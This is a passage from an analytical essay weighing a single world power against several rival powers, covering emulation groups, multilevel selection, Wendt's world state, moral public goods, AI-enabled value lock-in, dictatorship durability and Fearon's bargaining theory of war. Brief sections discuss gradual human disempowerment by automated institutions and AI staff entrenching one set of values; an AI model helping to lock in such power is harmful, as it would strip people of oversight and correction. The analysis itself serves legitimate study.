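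Hanson also thought that property, contracts and trade would bring most of the same benefits more cheaply. A copy could agree, before it was made, to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay its way. He concluded that Shulman had shown at most that groups of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's organisations, not that they had to be the size of a civilisation.

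Hanson's reply is strongest against the market argument. It is weaker against Shulman's war scenario, because contracts need an enforcer and no court there has authority over both sides. A group willing to lose 90% of its members would therefore still have an advantage. The reply also gives little reason to expect ordinary human values to survive. A mind that calmly accepts a contract to die when its money runs out is unusual too, and Hanson granted that selection would somewhat favour minds that accept such deals peacefully. He and Shulman disagreed about how large the winning groups would be, but on both accounts the winners would be less attached to their own survival than most people are.

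### Competition between groups

Loyalty can spread even though disloyal people do better within their own group, if loyal groups beat disloyal ones. Biologists call this multilevel selection. Turchin and Gavrilets (2009) used it in *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* to explain how humans went from living in bands of a few hundred to states of many millions.

Suppose one group of 100 people has 80 altruists and 20 selfish members, and a second has 20 altruists and 80 selfish members. Selfish members leave 10% more successors than altruists in both groups, but the first group works together so well that everyone in it leaves twice as many successors as their counterparts in the second. The first group's altruists leave 2 successors each and its selfish members 2.2, for a total of 160 altruists and 44 selfish people. The second group's altruists leave 1 each and its selfish members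 1.1, for a total of 20 altruists and 88 selfish people. The proportion of altruists has fallen in both groups, from 80% to 78% and from 20% to 19%, but in the whole population it has risen from 50% to 58%.

For most of history, the fiercest competition between groups was war. Turchin and Gavrilets cite estimates that it caused between 10% and 60% of male deaths in small-scale societies. War favoured groups that were united, inventive and, above all, large. But personal acquaintance can't hold a very large group together. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimated that people lose track of who owes what to whom once a group has more than about 150 members.

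People got past this limit in two ways. Shared dialects, clothes and religions let them recognise strangers as members of their own group. Hierarchies let a society grow by adding ranks, since each person had to deal with only one superior and a few subordinates. The empires that Turchin and Gavrilets examined had roughly one extra level of administration for each tenfold increase in population.

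The change also affected what people valued, or at least what they had to live with. Small-scale societies are fiercely egalitarian, with customs such as food sharing that keep anyone from getting far ahead. Large ones are typically very unequal. Inequality spread because societies with chiefs and kings could put more men on the battlefield, and the others lost to them or copied them. Hunter-gatherers never collectively decided to give up equality in return for size.

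Rulers chose to conquer their neighbours, so deliberate choice played a large part in this history. Selection determined which of their choices lasted. A king who preferred a small realm of equals might have kept it for his lifetime, but it was less likely to survive a few centuries.

The same theory implies that a singleton would remove the competition between groups that favours cooperation. With only one group within reach, loyalty to it would no longer help it beat rivals, and the remaining competition, between its members, would reward selfishness. In the example, altruism would decline steadily if the first group absorbed the second and nothing else changed. A singleton that had formed because its members cooperated well would have to preserve that cooperation deliberately, through education, law or control over who multiplies.

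### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) applies a related argument to AI. Companies, states and cultures serve human wishes partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and a public that mostly obeys. If AIs could do this work more cheaply, institutions would lose much of their reason to keep people satisfied.

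No AI would have to seize power for this to happen. A company might replace its staff because its competitors had replaced theirs. A government that drew most of its revenue from automated industry might have less need of its citizens' consent, like one that lives on oil revenue. These effects could reinforce each other, since wealthy automated companies would lobby for laws that would help them grow. Each decision would seem reasonable to the people who made it, but the institutions might end up pursuing growth or influence that benefited nobody.

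One objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. If those rights held, people could grow rich without working and tell the institutions what to do. But shares and votes only give people power if courts, police and officials enforce them, and the argument applies to those institutions too. Nobody has to intend the outcome, but the argument does depend on people failing, for a long time, to use the powers they still formally have. Competition between states gives them a reason not to use those powers, because a country that slowed its automation could fall behind others.

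### A world state that nobody designs

Selection removes the less successful, whereas self-organisation produces order across a whole system from local interactions, without a designer. A well-known example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In one version, white families in an all-white neighbourhood differ in how many black neighbours they will accept. The least tolerant family leaves when the first black family arrives, a slightly more tolerant one leaves when the second arrives, and so on. The neighbourhood can become entirely black even though almost none of the white families objected to living in a mixed one.

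Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argued that states are going through a process of this kind, and that it can end only in a world state with a monopoly on legitimate force. He compared it to a kitten growing into a cat, which happens without the kitten trying, unless disease or death intervenes. He guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years, but added that his argument did not depend on the date.

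Two forces drive the process. One is what Wendt calls the logic of anarchy, where anarchy means only that no authority stands above the states. States that fear one another get into arms races, in which each looks for better weapons and the others copy whatever works. Over time, war becomes more destructive and a world without a common authority becomes more dangerous.

Wendt didn't think fear alone would produce a world state. Nuclear powers can deter each other, so they may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. Even if all of them would be safer under a common power, each might be afraid to submit first. He therefore added a second force, the struggle for recognition, which he took from the philosopher Hegel.

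To recognise someone in this sense is to accept them as an independent person with rights, whom others may not kill or use as they please. It does not require admiring them. People want recognition badly enough to fight wars and revolutions for it, which makes it hard to deny them. Hegel added that denying it doesn't satisfy the master either, because he gets little from the respect of a slave he considers worthless. Wendt concluded that any order based on unequal recognition, whether of people or states, is unstable in the long run.

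He described five stages, each of which solves the main problem of the one before.

| Stage | What states accept | Why it doesn't last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing: each may conquer the others | One side wins, or they exhaust each other and agree to coexist |
| Society of states | Other states' right to exist, though limited wars remain legitimate | Better weapons make limited wars ruinous, and citizens dislike dying in them |
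| World society | A duty to settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help if a state turns aggressive |
| Collective security | A duty to defend any member under attack | Members are still sovereign, so they can leave, rearm and withdraw recognition |
| World state | An authority that enforces everyone's recognition | Wendt expected it to last, apart from temporary breakdowns |

The third stage leads to the fourth because countries that defend their peaceful neighbours are more likely to survive. Suppose that countries A and B are at peace and C threatens only B. If C conquers B, A will have an enemy on a border it no longer needed to guard, so A has a reason to defend B.

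Countries can also move away from a world state. Wendt argued that if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the Second World War, either they would have recognised the peoples they had conquered, creating a stable world state, or those peoples would eventually have broken away and the process of forming one would have resumed.

Wendt considered the final step the hardest to explain, because great powers already have most of what recognition would give them. He argued that their position would become uncomfortable, because small states and groups would get more destructive weapons and medium-sized states might unite to form new great powers. He thought a rational great power would eventually prefer binding rules to a world of growing threats. These threats might change a great power's mind, but they would not force it to accept binding rules, because it could instead spend more on surveillance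 and missile defence, or disarm the small states by force.

### What a world state of this kind would value

Wendt's world state could exist without a single army or leader. It might resemble a completed European Union covering the whole world, with local control over culture and the economy and national forces under a common command. But its purpose would be fairly definite, since it would have to treat every person, and every group that people identify with, as an equal before the law. A world state that failed to do so might still hold a monopoly on force, but Wendt expected its people to keep struggling until it changed or broke up.

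So the theory predicts at least one of a singleton's values without assuming that anyone chose it. That value concerns how members treat each other, and it leaves much else open, such as whether a world of equal citizens would cover the galaxy with temples or leave it as wilderness. Wendt expected poverty, pollution and crime to remain ordinary political problems.

Recognition would also go only to those who could struggle for it. Enslaved people and colonised nations made it harder for others to keep excluding them. Animals and people not yet born can't do that, so they would depend on others' sympathy, as they would in a power-weighted compromise.

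### Whether the end is inevitable

In 2005 the political scientist Vaughn Shannon objected that a theory of inevitable progress leaves too little room for human agency. Wendt had famously argued that anarchy is what states make of it. If so, states ought to be able to keep reshaping anarchy without ever replacing it. Wendt published a reply the same year, arguing that agency is compatible with teleology (explanation by the end towards which a process moves).

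Wendt had already given part of the answer in his original article. He held that many routes lead to a world state, and that people choose among them and are responsible for how much suffering they cause along the way. By ruling out war, a world state would also let people do things together that they can't do now. He advised states to help design it early, to get the best terms they could.

This answer gives people control over how they reach the final stage, but Shannon's objection wasn't about that. They would also control where they end up if any earlier stage could last. Mutual deterrence is an obvious candidate, since Wendt agreed that states might prefer it to surrendering their sovereignty. Another is a club of peaceful countries that all kept the right to leave but never used it. Wendt considered such a club unstable because recognition that depends on goodwill isn't secure, but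 an arrangement can be insecure in principle and still last for centuries.

The theory is also hard to test. Wendt cited the long decline in the number of independent political communities as evidence. He also counted the increase in states through twentieth-century decolonisation in his favour, arguing that peoples must win recognition before they can willingly join a larger whole. If both mergers and break-ups support the theory, neither can do much to confirm it. Wendt acknowledged that it is difficult to identify the end of history from inside it.

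The technologies in the other arguments create a further problem for Wendt's argument, which relies on oppression being hard to sustain. It is hard as long as rulers need human police and soldiers. But Shulman pointed out that copies of one loyal emulation could staff an entire police force, with one officer for each of the other residents, and that fresh copies could replace them before they had second thoughts. Rulers might then be able to sustain oppression permanently. Members of a superorganism also might not want recognition as individuals. If competition had favoured minds that were indifferent to deletion, a world state could be stable and deeply unequal without facing any struggle.

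### Singletons with no founders

Unlike Wendt's world state, Bostrom's two cases of a singleton without a ruler might have no institutions. In the first, everyone comes to share the same values, and together they would count as one agency even if they never met to decide anything.

Agents could come to hold the same values because they had all discovered the same moral truths, because they imitated each other, or because those with different values had died out. But holding the same values isn't always enough to prevent conflict. If everybody thinks "I should rule", they will still fight. They need to want the same outcome, such as a world without cruelty, whoever brings it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about whether reflection would make people's values converge also apply here.

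Bostrom's other case is a self-enforcing moral code, which tells its followers to favour others who follow it. Suppose each person deals with 100 others and gains 1 from an ordinary dealing. Followers gain 2 from each dealing with another follower, but each loses a total of 20 by obeying the code and checking on others. A person with 10 followers among their 100 partners would get 110 − 20 = 90 by joining, less than the 100 an outsider gets. With 30 followers, they would get 130 − 20 = 110. Once followers make up more than a fifth of the population, self-interest is enough to spread the code to everyone.

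The calculation is the same whether the code requires honesty and kindness or requires fasting every Tuesday and shunning anyone who doesn't. It depends on how easily followers can recognise each other, how much they gain by favouring each other and how many of them there are at the start. For the result to be a singleton, the code must also be detailed enough to coordinate the whole society's behaviour, and rules about fasting wouldn't be.

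Such a code could be very hard to change, because anyone who gave it up would lose the favour of everyone else. It might last even after people stopped believing in the reasons for it. Every member might privately wish the code were different and still punish those who broke it, since failing to punish them would also break the code.

### How selection weights values

A merger weights values mostly by their holders' power at the time of the deal, whereas selection weights them by how well those holders survive, spread and win. The difference grows with time. Suppose factions A and B have 60 and 40 units of resources. They never fight, but A spends more on parks and so grows at 2% a year, while B grows at 3%. A merger in proportion to resources would give A's values 60% of the weight at the start, about 36% after 100 years and about 1% after 500 years.

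A might foresee this and ask for an early merger. B would have reason to refuse, or to demand terms that reflected its future growth, as Tomasik advised small but growing movements to do. So far this is a matter of bargaining power, which a sufficiently far-sighted bargain could take into account.

But selection would also operate inside B. Suppose that B's founders value long holidays. Some of their descendants give up the holidays and grow at 4% a year, while the rest continue at 3%. If those who give up holidays start with 1% of B's resources, they will have about half after 475 years and nearly all a few centuries later. B would have outgrown A by then, but its founders would also have lost what they valued. At the start, they would gladly have agreed with A that everyone should keep both the parks and the holidays. By the time B is strong enough to dictate terms to A, hardly anyone on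 either side may want to bring the holidays back.

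## The case for a world with several powers

An early singleton could have protected the parks and the holidays that factions A and B lost to competition. But rivals also correct one another's mistakes, and nobody could correct a singleton's. If it pursued a bad goal, or made mistakes in pursuing a good one, everyone would have to live with the result.

### Errors that no outsider can correct

Bostrom expects a singleton to form eventually, but he lists as its main disadvantage that if it goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad. Its people would have no other country to escape to. When a state goes bad, the rest of the world limits the damage. Competitors may overtake a state with a ruinous economic system, or invade it. Some of its people may leave, and foreign inventions will eventually reach those who stay. Reformers can point to a neighbour that does better. East Germany lost so many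 people to the West that it built a wall in 1961 to keep them in. In 1989 East Germans found another way out through Hungary, and their government fell within months.

People usually oppose world government because they value national sovereignty, but *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (Somin, 2017) argues that someone who cares about all people equally should also fear it. It argues that a world government would reduce diversity and competition among governments, leave people with nowhere else to go, and could become a worldwide despotism. Whether people can leave affects whose values a government serves. A family can change the laws it lives under by emigrating, while one vote among millions almost never changes an election. A state that loses enough families also has a reason to change its laws.

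How much safety several powers provide depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose each of ten equal powers has a 1% chance per century of ruining only itself. The average loss is a hundredth of the world each century, the same as under a singleton with a 1% chance of ruining everything. But after a typical failure, nine powers remain, and they can take in refugees and rebuild. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten powers fail in the same century is one in 10²⁰.

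The comparison reverses for mistakes that spread. If any of the ten could release a plague that killed everyone, humanity would face a risk of nearly 10% a century, compared with 1% under a singleton. The failures also may not be independent, and ten governments that all copy the same mistake give little more protection than one. Hanson observes in *Will World Government Rot?* that officials everywhere already tend to follow a shared consensus on matters such as medicine, pandemics, finance and nuclear power.

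Bostrom adds that a singleton might need extra layers of bureaucracy, and that a nation trying to create one by force would have to fight powers able to resist. He also thinks that preventing a singleton could be harmful, because one of the several powers might later gain a decisive lead and could then impose far worse terms than a singleton that everyone had helped to design beforehand.

### Whether a world government would decay

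Hanson adds decay to the usual list of dangers. Life as a whole has accumulated innovations for billions of years, but individual organisms age and die. Large computer programs also age. Each hurried change makes their parts more dependent on one another, which makes the next change harder, until their owners discard them and write new ones. Legal systems become tangled in a similar way, though a ruler occasionally simplifies them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Old firms grow more slowly than young ones, and industries innovate less when a few firms dominate them.

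Some evidence suggests that states age too. Hanson cites *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023), which found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. But most of those states had neighbours or rebels ready to replace them. A state without neighbours might decay just as fast and still survive, because there would be nothing to replace it.

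Hanson leaves open whether global governance is more like an organism or the living world. It could be either, depending on how much internal competition it allowed. A singleton that let provinces try different laws, and let people move between them, would keep some of the benefits of competition. But it would have to tolerate provinces whose success made its own policies look bad, and no outside competitor would punish it if it stopped.

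A highly competent government could be worse than a decaying one. Hanson invented futarchy, a system in which people vote on how to measure success and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve it. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that societies may have relied on competition in the past partly because their governments weren't competent enough to replace it. More competent governments could replace much more of it. They would improve faster than before if their goals were sound, but would also go wrong faster if their goals were harmful.

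*Beware Competent World Govt* applies this to the whole planet. Hanson imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might suppress every potential rival while its population lived comfortably and shrank towards extinction. He doesn't consider this an immediate danger, since he thinks a world government of any existing type would be ineffective and probably short-lived. He argues that a competent government would pursue whatever goal its founders wrote down, so a small mistake in the goal matters more as the government becomes more competent.

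He also expects a world government to keep people from leaving. Even if it had brought population growth, economic rivalry and the drift of values under control, independent colonies around other stars could undo that. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* explains that distant colonies would be very hard to govern. A single colony that escaped control could eventually outgrow the rest. The authorities might therefore forbid distant settlement altogether, using the same power that would let them stop a wasteful race for the stars.

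Hanson argues in *Our Likely Future Filter* that such a ban is the most likely reason our descendants would never spread through the galaxy. He expects governments to decay, but thinks a rigid one could last once there was nothing left to invent, because it would only have to maintain what it had. Several world governments might therefore rise and fall before one became permanent. One reader replied that a ban would have to hold for the half a billion years during which the Earth can still support advanced life, and doubted that any arrangement could last so long. The ban would be a disaster for people who want the galaxies full of happy people, but those who would rather leave them as wilderness might be delighted.

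### Goods that everyone values a little

Several powers might still blend their values by trading, without a common decision-maker. MacAskill and Moorhouse warned that the gains would shrink if each party valued every extra galaxy as much as the last. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) points out that two such parties, each with one galaxy, can at most double what they have, and only if they find a use for both galaxies that each considers almost perfect. A hundredfold gain would require a single use that suited the values of a hundred parties almost perfectly, and there probably isn't one.

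Much larger gains are possible if the parties also share a weaker wish. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each can spend a unit of resources on a private good, such as simulations of themselves, or on a shared good, such as a civilisation of happy people. They value a unit of the shared good one thousandth as much as a unit of their own private good, whoever provides it, and don't value one another's private goods. Anyone who alone gives a unit to the shared good loses 1 and gains 0.001, so nobody gives. If everyone gives a unit, each person loses 1 and gets a million shared units, which are worth 1,000 to them.

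Forethought compares three ways of running a world with $100 trillion and 10 billion people. Each person wants some basic comforts, with diminishing returns, and also values private and shared goods in proportion to the amount spent on them. A dollar of private goods is worth 5 billion times as much to each person as a dollar of shared goods. The shared good is a moral public good, and people who don't pay for it get as much satisfaction from its existence as those who do.

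| Who decides | Basic comforts | Private goods | Shared goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

The last row follows from the size of the group. When everyone acts together, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion of shared goods. Each person values $5 billion of shared goods as much as $1 of private goods, so giving the dollar is worth twice as much to them as spending it privately. This also makes basic comforts less attractive by comparison, so people spend $100 each on them instead of $400. With fewer than 5 billion people, they would spend nothing on shared goods even if they cooperated perfectly.

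Forethought concludes that power should be spread widely but governance should not be highly fragmented. A million owners with nobody to coordinate them would waste nearly all the possible gains, and so would millions of tiny independent states. Forethought favours a government, or a fairly small number of governments, able to tax people for shared goods they have voted for. It adds that one would have to weigh this argument against many other considerations about how to distribute power.

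### Why volunteers might not pay

Voluntary contracts may not be enough, even though taxation seems heavy-handed when every contributor would gain a thousandfold. Each owner would do better still if all the others contributed and they didn't. Forethought at first expected such contracts to work, especially if superintelligent advisers drew them up.

One remedy is an assurance contract, under which nobody pays unless enough people sign. One stubborn or careless person can wreck a contract that requires everyone to sign. If it requires 90%, each person may hope the others will reach the target without them. Forethought modelled 1,000 people who each value a shared dollar at 1% of a private one. In the equilibrium it studied, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who each value a shared dollar at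 0.001% of a private one, a successful contract would give each signatory $900 of benefit for $1, but the chance of success is 0.001%.

More advanced minds might find new ways to avoid contributing to a shared good. Someone who expected an organiser to approach everyone who cared about the good could alter their own preferences beforehand, so that they really didn't care. The organiser would then ask only the others to contribute. Everyone has the same incentive to do this, so the deal could collapse because nobody still wanted it. Forethought cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato (2010) that certain one-shot voluntary schemes can't guarantee that everyone contributes, but schemes with several rounds might do better.

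None of this requires a singleton. Suppose the million owners are divided equally among five states, each of which can tax its 200,000 citizens. A tax of one unit per person would bring 200,000 shared units, worth 200 to each taxpayer, even if the other four states did nothing, so each state has a reason to levy it. With 2,000 states of 500 citizens, the same tax would be worth only 0.5 to each taxpayer, less than the unit each pays, and no state would levy it alone.

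A few large powers could still fail to fund shared goods that people value very weakly. If the owners valued a shared unit at one 300,000th of a private one, a worldwide tax of one unit per owner would be worth about 3.3 units to each of them. The same tax in only one of the five states would be worth about 0.67 units to each, less than the one unit they pay. The states would therefore have to agree on joint taxes, and each would be tempted to let the others pay, though five governments are few enough that they could negotiate directly. A democratic singleton would not need such an agreement, while a singleton run by one selfish person would fund none of these goods. In this model, the number of people who share power matters more than the number of governments.

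### How far the argument for spreading power holds

The results depend on what people want. Many people today give a fixed share of their income to good causes and don't give more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. If future people behaved the same way, neither cooperation nor the distribution of power would change how much they spent on shared goods.

A dictator looks better than in the table when private goods have diminishing returns, because one person runs out of private wishes sooner than a billion people do. Forethought found that for several such utility functions, a dictator would fund more shared goods than many people acting separately, but fewer than the same people acting together. For others, the dictator would fund the most. Suppose 100 people have 1,000 units in total, each wants exactly one private unit, and each values a shared unit at 0.005. If they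 all gave up their private unit to fund shared goods, each would gain 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, which is less than the private unit is worth. So they keep 100 units for themselves and spend 900 on shared goods, while a dictator with the same wishes would keep one and spend 999.

People may also prefer to cooperate with those most like them. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a unit of national benefit at a hundredth of a private unit and a unit of universal benefit at a ten-thousandth. Cooperating with a billion compatriots multiplies the value of a contribution by 10 million (1 billion × 0.01), while cooperating with all 10 billion people multiplies it by 1 million (10 billion × 0.0001). The nationalist therefore prefers to contribute to the nation. A world of several powers would make this easy because its states would already be able to collect taxes. The resulting blend of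 values could be a set of national projects that do little for humanity as a whole.

The things people agree to value might also be bad. They could agree to punish wrongdoers savagely, or to care only for minds like their own when other minds could flourish more. A shared goal also gives extortionists something to threaten that everyone in the group cares about. Forethought judged that most groups would still come out ahead by their own standards, but people who mainly want to prevent terrible outcomes would bear more of the risk and get less of the benefit.

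An idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds might lead even a dictator to fund shared goods. If the universe is vast enough, it may contain enormous numbers of agents who reason much as the dictator does. He can't influence them, but each of his choices is evidence of what they choose. If he spends on private goods, they probably do too, and their private goods are worthless to him. If he spends on something they all value, he has evidence that it exists in a great many other places. He can't free-ride, because holding back would be evidence that the others were holding back too. On this view, how widely power was spread on Earth would matter much less. But the argument would persuade only rulers who accepted this unusual decision theory and believed that their choices were closely enough correlated with those of distant agents.

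### How long the first values would last

A singleton that started badly would do less harm if it soon changed. Tyrannies have changed mainly because tyrants die. This point is central to the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008; highlights posted on Econlib, 2005). He argued that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders hands over to successors who believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime must either fall behind or let its future leaders learn from those countries, which may destroy the leaders' faith in the regime. Stalin's and Mao's successors abandoned much of what the two had stood for. Caplan therefore feared any technology that solved the succession problem and any political movement towards world government.

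He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admitted that the figure involved a good deal of guesswork (Econlib, 2008). *Stable totalitarianism*, a career guide's overview of the problem posted on the EA Forum, also stresses how many unlikely steps would have to come first. A regime would have to dominate much of the world before it could begin to make its rule permanent.

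Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, described how artificial general intelligence could remove the succession problem. An institution could store its founders' values digitally in great detail, perhaps as working copies of their minds that later officials could consult about hard cases. Its AI staff wouldn't age, and the institution could replace any that no longer matched a stored original.

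Simple copying could preserve the institution's values for this long. Suppose it keeps 11 copies, each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of corruption each year, and every year the majority version replaces any copy that differs. The values are lost only if at least six copies are corrupted in the same year, which would happen about once in two quadrillion years if failures are independent. Flaws that affected every copy at once, such as a mistake in the comparison program, would be far more dangerous than random faults.

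Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, if it controlled enough of the world's economic and military power to defend itself. This conclusion is about what will become feasible, and it leaves open whether anyone would build such an institution and whether its founders could state their values correctly the first time.

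MacAskill's 2025 Forethought essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, examines more ways the present could lock in the future. He expects the variance in the future's value, meaning how widely its possible outcomes differ in value, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI takeover. The possible causes in his Forethought summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, include institutions enforced by AI, a global concentration of power, space settlement, people who never die, newly designed beings, and the ability to rewrite one's own motives. He isn't very confident that any of these will occur.

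Only some of the ways values could be locked in involve a singleton. Five powers could each be ruled by an immortal dictator, or each could breed citizens who were unable to doubt the official creed. The world would then have five locked-in sets of values instead of one. There would be more variety, and the powers might go on competing, but the citizens of each would be no freer to change their minds than under a similar singleton.

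Hanson doubts that permanence is the right thing to worry about. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* he notes that even a power that dominated the Earth would probably meet expanding alien civilisations in about a billion years. He also objects to MacAskill's proposal for enough central power to halt change for a while and limit competition between values, so that the most aggressive culture doesn't simply win. An authority with enough power to keep the world's options open could also use it to impose one set of values.

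### What dictatorships suggest

In 2013 Armstrong posted a plan on LessWrong for researching how likely a world government would be to become a lasting tyranny. After an informal look at the examples he knew, he concluded, to his surprise, that dictatorships are not stable end-points. Regimes seemed most likely to get worse just after a violent change, and unlikely to get much worse after the first few generations of leaders. Half-democratic countries such as nineteenth-century Britain often kept improving. He stressed that he was not a social scientist and that others needed to check these impressions systematically.

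Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) did some of that work in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, which catalogued the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They counted a regime as over when its ruling group lost control, even if another autocratic group replaced it, as happened in about half of regime changes. Geddes had earlier estimated that military regimes lasted roughly nine years on average, personal dictatorships 15 and single-party states 23. These findings only partly support Armstrong, because particular ruling groups don't last but other autocrats often replace them. A world tyranny could therefore fall and be replaced by another.

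If the same risks applied to a world government, Caplan's 5% estimate would be far too high. An average life of 25 years implies about a 4% chance of falling each year, and a regime with that risk has roughly two chances in a billion billion of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance, its yearly risk would have to be below 0.07%.

One reason to take the danger seriously is that a world government would escape several of these risks. No foreign army could invade it, no neighbour could shelter its exiles or arm its rebels, and its later rulers would have no freer society to imitate. Armstrong wondered whether Britain would have become more democratic without the example of revolutionary France, and whether the eastern bloc would have collapsed if its people had not fled. But soldiers and ambitious insiders overthrow many autocrats, and a world government would still have both. To be safe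 from them, it would need better surveillance than any past regime had, or machines that obeyed more reliably than officers do.

Having no outside rivals could weaken a government. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government* suggested that if the United States had no such rivals, its member states would have less reason to stay together and more reason to take what they could for themselves, and the country might eventually break up. Rivalry is part of why people tolerate a common government, so a singleton might not last long without police strong enough to hold it together.

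### Tokugawa Japan

Armstrong proposed studying isolated societies and named Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns as the most obvious case. The Tokugawa family took power in 1603. In the 1630s it forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese, leaving the Dutch as the only European traders. Some trade with China, Korea and the Ryukyu Islands continued. The shoguns made the regional lords spend every other year in the capital, Edo, and leave their families there as hostages. Apart from a large rebellion in 1637–38, the country was mostly at peace for more than two centuries.

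Some of the founders' policies lasted as long as the regime or longer. The next government kept their ban on Christianity until 1873. Yet thousands of families near Nagasaki had practised the religion in secret throughout, and some of them revealed themselves to a French priest in 1865. The official social order ranked warriors above merchants until the regime ended, but by then many warriors were deeply in debt to merchants. A government can keep its rules fixed for centuries while people's beliefs and lives diverge from them.

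The Tokugawa regime fell in 1868, only 15 years after American warships arrived and demanded that Japan open its ports. This fits the theory that isolation protects a government and outside pressure brings it down. But the lords of Satsuma and Chōshū, who led the overthrow, had always kept their own armies, which a true singleton would not have allowed. The previous shoguns, the Ashikaga, held office for about 235 years without closing the country, although they lost control of most of it well before the end. Isolation may have contributed less to the Tokugawa's long rule than their control over the lords did. Armstrong admitted that none of the available cases fits well, and that the one he would most like to study, a large, modern and isolated democracy, has never existed.

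### Weighing tyranny against other disasters

Armstrong wanted these probabilities for a practical decision. A singleton could reduce the risk of nuclear war and make dangerous technologies easier to control, but it might become a permanent tyranny. He counted a singleton as acceptable if it was at least as good as any of today's developed democracies, since people who disagree about the ideal society can mostly agree on that standard.

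As an invented example, suppose the chance of a disaster that destroys civilisation is 20% with several powers and 5% with a singleton. Someone who considers permanent tyranny as bad as destruction should then prefer the singleton if its chance of becoming a tyranny is below about 16%. At 16%, the chance of avoiding both outcomes is 0.95 × 0.84, or about 80%, the same as with several powers. Someone who considers tyranny half as bad should accept a chance of up to about 32%. Someone who thinks several powers could avoid most disasters by cooperating would set the threshold much lower.

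Armstrong's side of the discussion defended the benefits of a singleton by comparing forests with fisheries. Many countries manage their own forests well, while fleets from many countries have overfished the seas they share. A reader objected that a government can make one company responsible for one piece of forest, but fish move between areas, so even a single government would have to enforce quotas on everybody. A fair test would use fish that live within one country's waters.

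Armstrong also warned against long arguments over how to improve a singleton, for instance by making its government completely transparent. If a singleton is worth having when the risk of tyranny is below a threshold of 16%, transparency that cuts the risk from 12% to 10% doesn't change the decision, but transparency that cuts it from 30% to 10% does. Another reader thought this too strict, because anyone who already planned to promote a singleton should want the safest one available.

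## Whether a bargain over values could be kept

Factions A and B could both gain by merging, dividing the world, or drawing lots for it, but only if each kept the agreement later, when it might benefit more from breaking it. People who expect a singleton to merge its members' values think the parties could find a way to bind themselves to the agreement. People who expect one agent's values to prevail think the stronger party would take the rest of the world as soon as it could, and that the weaker party would foresee this and refuse to sign.

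### Why rivals miss deals they would both prefer

Fearon's two main explanations for costly wars were hidden information and promises that can't be trusted. As an example of the first, suppose A has a secret missile that gives it a 60% chance of winning. B doesn't know about the missile and thinks its own chance is 55%. If they are dividing 100 units and a war would destroy 10, A expects 54 units from fighting and B expects 49.5, so no division satisfies both. A could tell B about the missile, but A would say the same without one. Showing B the missile would be more convincing, but it might help B defend against it.

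Fearon analysed a model in which A doesn't know how bad B would find a war, and makes one demand that B must accept or fight over. Letting B speak first doesn't change the risk of war in the equilibria he studied. B would say whatever led to the smallest demand, however bad it would really find a war, so A ignores the message. To be believed, B has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do. A small nation may even fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subdue.

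Fearon admitted that he knew of no clear case in which leaders concluded from an opponent's toughness that their own side was less likely to win. He suggested that faulty reasoning might explain more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. AIs that could inspect each other's forces and calculate the odds in the same way might avoid both sources of disagreement.

Even rivals who agree on their odds in a fight may be unable to trust each other. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. A gunslinger who is killed also can't retaliate, so the two can't build trust through repeated dealings as shopkeepers and customers do.

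Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and a war would destroy 10 of them. A would win 70% of the time if it struck first, but only 45% of the time if B did. A then expects 63 units from a surprise attack and B expects 49.5. A treaty that left neither tempted to attack would have to give them 112.5 units in total, but there are only 100. If A's chances were instead 62% and 58%, a treaty could work, but only if it gave A between 55.8 and 62.2 units. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages large enough to rule out any treaty had caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before then.

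### When one side is growing stronger

Fearon considered the fear of a rising rival a more common cause of war. Suppose the world produces 1 unit a year for 100 years, and a war at any time would destroy a tenth of what remained. A has a 60% chance of winning now but will have a 95% chance in ten years. B can expect 36 units (40% of 90) from fighting now. In ten years it could expect only about 4 (5% of 81), so A would need to offer it no more than that. Even if A gave B everything the world produced until then, B would get only about 14 units by waiting, so it would do better to fight now.

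A and B would both rather make a deal that gave B 40 units spread over the century than fight. A would promise this today, but nobody could hold A to the promise once it was stronger. B therefore attacks now because it fears the peace terms A will be able to dictate, even if it doesn't expect A to attack or think A is unusually greedy. According to Fearon, a similar fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914.

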